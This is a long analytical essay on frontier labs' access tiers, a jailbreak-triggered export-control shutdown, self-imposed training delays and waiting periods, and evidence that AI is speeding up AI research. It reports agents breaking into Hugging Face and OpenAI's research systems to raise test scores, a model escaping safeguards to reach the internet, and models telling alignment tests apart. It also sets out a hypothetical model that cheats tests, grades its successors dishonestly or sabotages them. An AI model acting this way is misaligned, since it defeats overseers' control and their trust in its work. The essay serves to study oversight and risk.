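Anthropic thought the danger was small. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its cheap Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, cutting off Fable 5 hardly hindered attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testers, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong.

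Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

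*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention that led to the suspension of general access to a model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. The case shows that a government can have a frontier model withdrawn within a day if the lab has kept the weights private. The same order could not have withdrawn an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

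The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). So it restricted internal use, which Anthropic's tiers do not restrict, but only for some staff. American researchers could keep using the models to develop new ones, while customers could not use them at all. An order meant to slow self-improvement would have restricted the researchers and let customers keep their access.

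The government had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify such a step. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Such a standard could prevent another sudden shutdown over a minor flaw, but labs and governments would still have to agree on the scores.

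Since then, the US government has had a regular role in access to the most powerful tier. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also reviews each new applicant for Specialized Access together with the government. A foreign hospital or power company that wants the least restricted model for security work may therefore need the agreement of both Anthropic and the US government.

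### Who should decide

Even people who accept that some users should not have a dangerous ability can object to a company deciding who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so a lab that chooses which firms get access also influences which succeed. The lab also gains commercially, because limiting access lets it sell a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly.

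Access also falls far short of the need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, at most roughly one in a thousand of that number. The partners' repairs protect many others who use the same software, but they do little for a small firm with unusual software.

OpenAI's defence is that it wants clear criteria and automated identity checks, rather than its staff's preferences, to determine who gets access. It has written that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This defence is stronger for its lower access levels, which admit thousands of people, than for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered only to a limited group. OpenAI also writes the criteria itself, so it still influences who gets access.

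Anthropic defends its choices mainly by pointing to the harm misuse could do. A mistaken approval could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, while a researcher who is mistakenly refused loses some time. Anthropic has also published its criteria, lets individuals apply, and aims to send a decision or a request for more information within seven working days. But it can narrow or withdraw access after granting it, and its published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company.

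The published rules also don't account for every case. Under the October criteria, the programme is for defence, and Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military or intelligence customers. But the Financial Times had reported in June that the company was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic may have good reasons to treat its own government differently from other applicants, but outsiders can't judge those reasons from criteria that leave out the arrangement.

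In cybersecurity and biology, the labs have a good case for deciding who may use their models until someone better placed takes over. The models have abilities that could be used to kill people or shut down essential services, and in June no public body had a working procedure for deciding who should have access. A lab that waited for such a procedure would meanwhile have to release its model to everybody or to nobody. The labs also have no particular reason to want a hospital or a vaccine researcher to fail.

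The case for a limit is weaker when it applies to other AI developers, because the company setting it has a reason to want them to fail. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the limit to pulling up the ladder, because other labs, universities and open-source developers find it harder to catch up if only the leader can use the best model for AI research. Lambert thinks the remedy is a strong open-source community, whose models people can inspect and change. Open models would end the gatekeeping, but they would also remove any way to keep a dangerous ability from someone who wants to misuse it.

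A less drastic remedy would be to have outsiders check how Anthropic applies its limits. Since June, users have been able to see when Fable refuses to help with AI development, but nobody outside Anthropic can see the overall pattern of refusals or tell whether the classifier blocks university researchers more often than dangerous competitors. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside every frontier lab could check this if the rules gave them access to the records.

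After the June shutdown, Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a lasting and transparent process for government decisions about releases. Such a law could take the decision about who may use a model away from companies that profit from that decision.

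## Limits that labs place on themselves

Access tiers leave a lab free to use its own best model however it likes. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also limited themselves. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, the second time because a model had accessed the internet without permission. Anthropic postponed a training run, although it had no such incident, and promised to wait two weeks before letting a new model help build later ones.

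### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition for a longer delay, which leaves Anthropic to judge its own progress: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

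Much of the extra time is for computer security. Someone who stole the weights could use the model to build a successor, whatever Anthropic had promised about its own use. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It is hard to tell from this count how much safer the weights are, because a thief may need only one serious flaw. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, Anthropic is also building computing clusters for sensitive models that only a few people can access, replacing some outside software with its own, and cleaning up its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Cleaning up the practice tasks matters for alignment because a model rewarded for cheating on them learns to cheat.

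Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead, and 12% of a 12-month lead.

But starting a training run six weeks late sets a lab back by less than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and any better training methods its researchers find in December can go into the run that starts in January. This probably explains why Lifland estimates the delay's effect at only two or three days.

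Some people doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices at the same time, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

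According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. They came mainly from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, and will stay in their new jobs indefinitely. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

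These moves may slow Anthropic down more than the postponed run does. If they made its capabilities research 5% slower, Anthropic would lose about 18 days of progress over a year, several times Lifland's estimate for the training delay. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower if AI agents can do the work of the people who left. But the loss grows for as long as those people stay away, whereas the training delay happens once.

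Anthropic also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. Only the second measure directly slows self-improvement, because it restricts internal use.

Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible worry about one led to the delay. But Anthropic was under pressure. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also mentions rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown.

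Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the company could not have known how the market would react. Still, other labs will now find it harder to argue that their shareholders would never accept a delay.

### The 14-day wait

Under its other new limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit. During the wait, Anthropic can still test the model or use it for other work.

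The wording leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion. It must decide which models advance the frontier, and a lab that improves its models in many small steps could say that no single step does. It must also decide which research is aimed at capabilities. If a new model fixes a fault in the software that runs experiments, both safety and capability researchers benefit. For his estimates, Lifland assumes that a wait applies to every incremental improvement, and he admits that this is generous.

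In a hypothetical schedule, the lab that built Heron finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, so each model is the newest for 90 days. The table uses this schedule to compare the effects of Anthropic's 14-day wait with those of the 60- and 90-day waits that Amodei recommends for legislation.

| Length of wait | Days as the newest model lost to capability research | Days left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
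| 14 days | 14 | 76 | 16% |
| 60 days | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| 90 days | 90 | 0 | 100% |

With a 14-day wait, Heron misses the first two weeks of work on its successor and helps with the rest. With a 60-day wait, it helps only in the last month, and by then the lab may have made most of the important decisions. With a 90-day wait, Heron becomes available on the day the lab finishes its successor, so it contributes nothing to that model.

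Even the 90-day wait only slows self-improvement. Once the wait is over, Heron can help to build the model after its successor, so each cycle takes 180 days instead of 90. Meanwhile, the lab can freely use every model older than Heron to write code, run experiments and analyse the results.

How much a wait delays the lab therefore depends on how much better Heron is than the previous model. Suppose Heron makes research 25% faster than the older model does. The lab would need 90 days to build the successor with Heron's help throughout, or 112.5 days with only the older model. By the earlier formula, a wait then delays the successor by a fifth of the wait's length. The 14-day wait delays it by about 3 days, the 60-day wait by 12 days and the 90-day wait by 18 days.

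This changes the last row of the table slightly. If the wait makes the successor take 108 days, the lab can use Heron for the last 18. The wait would keep Heron out of its successor's development completely only if it lasted the full 112.5 days that the lab needs without Heron.

A wait of fixed length matters more as AI research speeds up. If the lab finished a new model every 30 days, a 14-day wait would cover almost half of each model's time as the newest, and a 60-day wait would last until two more models had appeared. When each model helps to build the next, each step takes at least as long as the wait, however fast the research is. A 14-day wait therefore allows at most about 26 steps a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. The lab could produce models more often, but only by building some of them with help from older models.

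The best argument for a waiting period is that it is a small burden while AI speeds up research only modestly, but limits the pace of research if that speedup becomes very large. Whether a limit of 26 links a year is useful is a separate question.

### Whether two weeks is enough

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks neither 14 days nor 60 to 90 days would contain the risk. Amodei opposes full self-improvement, but his policies could still let the whole industry get dangerously close to it, Yoon argues.

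The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. After Amodei's September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been fairer. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that rapid self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Waiting 14 days with each generation would delay that by at most 84 days, and waiting 60 or 90 days would delay it by at most about 12 or 18 months. The real delays would be shorter, because Anthropic would keep working with its older models.

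Lifland is more positive. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay by about four weeks the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He calls this "non-negligible" and thinks labs also benefit from practising this way of slowing down. But he wants a longer wait, because he expects making the risk very small to take many years.

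Amodei's essay partly answers these criticisms. He writes that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation.

That answer makes more sense if the wait is a quarantine. Suppose a new model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its successors' training. If it starts work on the day it is finished, it may do damage before anyone has tested it properly. Two weeks could be enough to find some such problems, though not ones that take months of use to appear or that the model hides during tests. Anthropic would also have to keep the model away from research for longer if the tests went badly. If the wait is meant to give alignment researchers more time, 14 days is far too short, and Yoon's criticism is right.

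Howard's June test is much stricter, since it would bar the top lab from using its best model for frontier research. If rivals took 90 days to catch up, the restriction would last as long as the 90-day wait in the table.

It also matters whether outsiders can tell if Anthropic keeps its promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began independently assessing the company's models and safety practices in October, so it may be able to check. But the public would have to rely on METR's conclusions. When METR published the assessment that found Anthropic's development speed had doubled, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered important, saying it was commercially sensitive, according to 凤凰网.

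Critics also complained that Anthropic had lobbied against some stricter AI rules and for limits on the government's power to intervene. A spokesperson replied that the company's view of regulating before harm occurs had changed in recent years.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Reinforcement learning is a natural thing to pause after such an incident, because it trains agents to pursue a score.

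The second pause was broader. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in September an OpenAI model that only the company's staff could use got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what had changed at OpenAI. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the closed environment so that staff can close them off. If someone orders a halt, a central system can take no more than 35 seconds to stop a training job's model from producing output. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model has to pass a review before it moves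 from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about a quarter as long as Anthropic's delay, but it stopped more kinds of work, covering evaluation as well as training. It also had a more definite purpose. A model had escaped, and OpenAI could look for the flaw that let it out, fix it and test the fix. Anthropic has to decide whether its alignment is good enough for the next generation of models, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that.

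OpenAI, however, stopped only after something had gone wrong. A pause like this works if the first serious failure is recoverable, as it was in September. Anthropic's delay does not depend on such luck, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it slows progress by only a few days.

OpenAI's review of a model before staff can use it may be the most important change for self-improvement. The review comes just before a model could start helping to build its successor, so OpenAI could use it to impose a wait like Anthropic's, or a longer one. But a company that reviews its own models under commercial pressure may also approve them quickly.

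On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time and would restrict what labs build, whereas a waiting period restricts only how soon labs may use what they have built.

### What labs had promised about stopping

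Well before these pauses, labs had promised in writing to stop under certain conditions. Sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They chose their own thresholds, and most of the detail is in their safety policies.

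Anthropic made one of the firmest promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, inspired by those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise applied regardless of what its rivals were doing.

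Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding safeguards are only industry recommendations. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead. It still says it would delay development if it were ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

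Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise to slow down, which was reasonable if its rivals were going to race. But it did so about four months before it asked for a way to slow down together, and in the meantime nothing replaced its commitment to stop. People who had trusted Anthropic because of that commitment had good reason to feel let down.

The November delay looks a lot like what the 2023 policy would have required, except that it was voluntary. Anthropic found that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and postponed the training. Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on the company's beliefs, which a lab with a great deal of money at stake may be slow to change.

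OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 was unusually specific about self-improvement. It set a "critical" threshold, which a model would reach if it was equivalent to a superhuman AI researcher, or if AI made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is high. Anthropic doubled its pace in a year, which is well short of a fivefold speed-up, although the two figures have different baselines. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to rewrite its safety rules, which it is free to do because it sets them itself.

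Google DeepMind's promise was more flexible. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, the company promised to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before the protections were ready. The company could therefore follow the policy without pausing. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, the use that matters most for self-improvement.

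Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promised to stop developing a model whose risk was critical and could not be reduced. But the framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that could build its own successor would not have triggered that promise. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said it might temporarily shut down a system to prevent a catastrophe, but it did not promise to stop training at any particular level of ability.

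Among Chinese developers, Zhipu made the general promise in Seoul. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025, when it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework under which developers should suspend developing or deploying a model that crosses a red line. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, have apparently published no comparable commitment to stop.

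## How close self-improvement is, and how dangerous

Most of these promises depend on a lab noticing that its models have become dangerous. For self-improvement, the lab has to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard even for people inside the lab. Anthropic has published several attempts to measure this, and in autumn 2026 it let METR check the result.

### What Anthropic measured

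In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company introduced its coding agent. Anthropic counted only lines it could trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Research does not speed up as much as code output, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring the next model forward by that much.

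Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much research output increases when AI helps researchers produce more code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model implies that eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 (Kwa 2026). Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job and researchers may ask for code they barely need. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

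In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear what this figure means. If it means that everyone in effect does four hours of work in one, the change is enormous.

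Anthropic thinks, with good reason, that the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

One test of AI progress doesn't rely on opinions. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with, so it does not mean Anthropic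 can train its real models 52 times as fast. But both models started from the same code, so the gap does show that Mythos Preview was far better at this task.

In all that work, a person had set the goal and a computer could score the answer. Anthropic's most informative study instead tested how well its models decide what to try next. It used real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

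The first test covered only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, so a model with no better judgement would win many of the comparisons as long as it made different mistakes. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results show that Mythos Preview can often suggest a way out when a researcher is stuck, but that letting it choose every step would probably make research worse. If researchers go astray in a fraction b of all moments, the judge would prefer the model's idea in 0.64b + 0.20(1 − b) of all moments. That is more than half only if b is above about 68%, and skilled researchers are surely not wrong that often. The 20% may slightly understate the models' ability, since an idea as good as the researcher's might not count as better. Still,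 the improvement from 51% to 64% is real progress, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### How fast the models are improving

Even if everyone at a lab works faster, its models may not improve any sooner. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models.

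METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

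METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The missing parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its analysis of bottlenecks.

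The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, so METR may have measured the same one-time gain arriving a year later. METR agrees that things other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

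OpenAI's own data show a more dramatic change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about what comes next shrank by about 2% a year before February and at a rate of about 14% a year afterwards.

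This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Capability indexes have also kept to their old trend, even though OpenAI's loss has departed from its own. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

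AI may not have caused the sudden fall in loss either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at once. If that is right, loss will go back to falling slowly when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

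These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at almost exactly the disputed number. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in the confidential version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

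When a measured value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether it has passed 2, so a lab that stops only when it is sure it has crossed such a threshold will stop late.

### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a job helps less than people expect, because the other parts still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days. It goes about 3.6 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the whole goes

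1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI automates 80% of the work on a project, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if the AI is infinitely fast. After that, a lab gains most by automating the remaining fifth, which in AI research probably includes choosing what to study, checking results and waiting for experiments to run.

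This is a strong argument against assuming that faster coding leads straight to runaway progress, but it treats the mix of work as fixed, and researchers can change how they work. If experiments become easy to run, they can try twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa points out that if coding took half of researchers' time and everything else were a strict bottleneck, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so either the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or a lot of the new code is of little use.

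Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers enormously. Models improve because labs use more compute and researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, a threefold gain from labour alone needs nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that the true multiple is around ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated it at about twelve.

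By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up more than 90% of researchers' work. That work would have to include many of the judgement calls that Mythos Preview handled poorly in April. Newer models may have become much better at them. If they haven't, Cotra's figure is too high and something else, such as reasoning training, explains part of the acceleration. The staff reports are weak evidence because people have estimated such things badly before.

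AI can speed up research without the speed-up sustaining itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models whether progress would keep accelerating if a lab stopped adding people and chips. In the model, it would if each one-point rise on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate, published before METR's assessment, is 9%. At that level, AI helps build better AI, but each round helps too little to keep progress accelerating. The figure has been rising, so the paper does not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

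They also warn about growth spurts, in which AI may quickly improve the parts of training where a computer can score the result, then run out of room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Anthropic's 52-fold result comes from work of this kind.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, because progress has already doubled in speed without a matching increase in compute. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

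AI is very probably speeding up AI research already, and full self-improvement within a year or two is plausible enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a trend that is only a year old, which is a poor way to predict, but forecasts that assumed slower progress have done badly too. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

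### How small faults could grow

Giving work to AI can remove a bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is people checking what AI has done, it also removes a safeguard. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That makes it a valuable second check, but on its own it would have missed the other two thirds.

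A fault in a model's behaviour could pass to its successors, whereas ordinary bugs mostly stay in the program where they occur. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, has a slight tendency to write programs that pass their tests without doing the job. The lab uses Heron to write practice tasks for the next model and to grade its answers. Some of these tasks are easy to cheat on, and Heron sometimes gives full marks to answers that cheat. The next model learns to cheat a little more often, and then it writes the tasks for the model after that.

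Say the fault affects 1 task in 1,000, and would become 1.5 times as common with each generation. After ten generations it affects 58 tasks in 1,000. Now suppose that the lab's checks remove 40% of the fault each time. It then shrinks by a tenth per generation, and after ten generations it affects about 1 task in 2,900. If a fault grows by a factor g in each generation and checks remove a share c of it, it dies out only if

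g × (1 − c) < 1

which here means that checks have to remove more than a third. So a lab doesn't need perfect checks to be safe, but slightly worse ones can turn a shrinking problem into a growing one. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic, which raises the possibility that faults could compound, gives no measurements of it.

Checks on AI models may become less effective. They remove the faults people can see, so those that survive tend to be hidden. If a lab builds models faster, it also has less time to examine each one. Models have also become better at recognising tests. A study listed in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test would pass its faults on to the models it helps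 build without anyone noticing.

But many faults will not last, because a lab can throw away a bad set of practice tasks, compare a new model with older ones, and keep people in charge of the rules for training. Better models may also find faults that people miss. The argument applies only to faults that pass from one model to the next and escape the checks. Someone who expects few such faults can reasonably be much less worried, though even one could be enough to be dangerous.

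Self-improvement could be dangerous even if every model did exactly what its makers wanted. The ability to make weapons or break into networks would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences. And if a lab no longer needed most of its researchers, fewer people would be in a position to object to what it was building.

### The break-ins of 2026

The best public evidence of how badly models can behave comes from tests that went wrong. In one test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score. OpenAI has also reported a breach on 19 July in which agents taking a hacking test gained unauthorised access to the company's own research infrastructure (linked by dprkay, 2026, in *dprkay's Shortform*). In a third case, a model's unauthorised internet access led to OpenAI's September pause.

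These incidents matter for self-improvement because automated research also relies on scores. An agent whose job is to raise the next model's test results has an incentive to take shortcuts, and in July agents took shortcuts that no one had authorised. The breach of OpenAI's research systems is especially worrying because a model would have to get into such systems before it could tamper with its successor's training, though getting in is still far from tampering.

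The incidents do not show that self-improvement is close, or that faults pass from one generation of models to the next. None of these agents was designing a successor, and a model can be good at breaking into computers but unable to work out what research to do next. The July agents were taking hacking tests, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how agents act during ordinary research. Working out how common such failures are would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble.

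Cotra considers METR's finding a much bigger reason for concern than the attack on Hugging Face. That is true when the question is how soon self-improvement might arrive, but the break-ins are better evidence of how models might behave when it does, because an index of test scores doesn't show what a model will do to get a higher score.

### What would change people's minds

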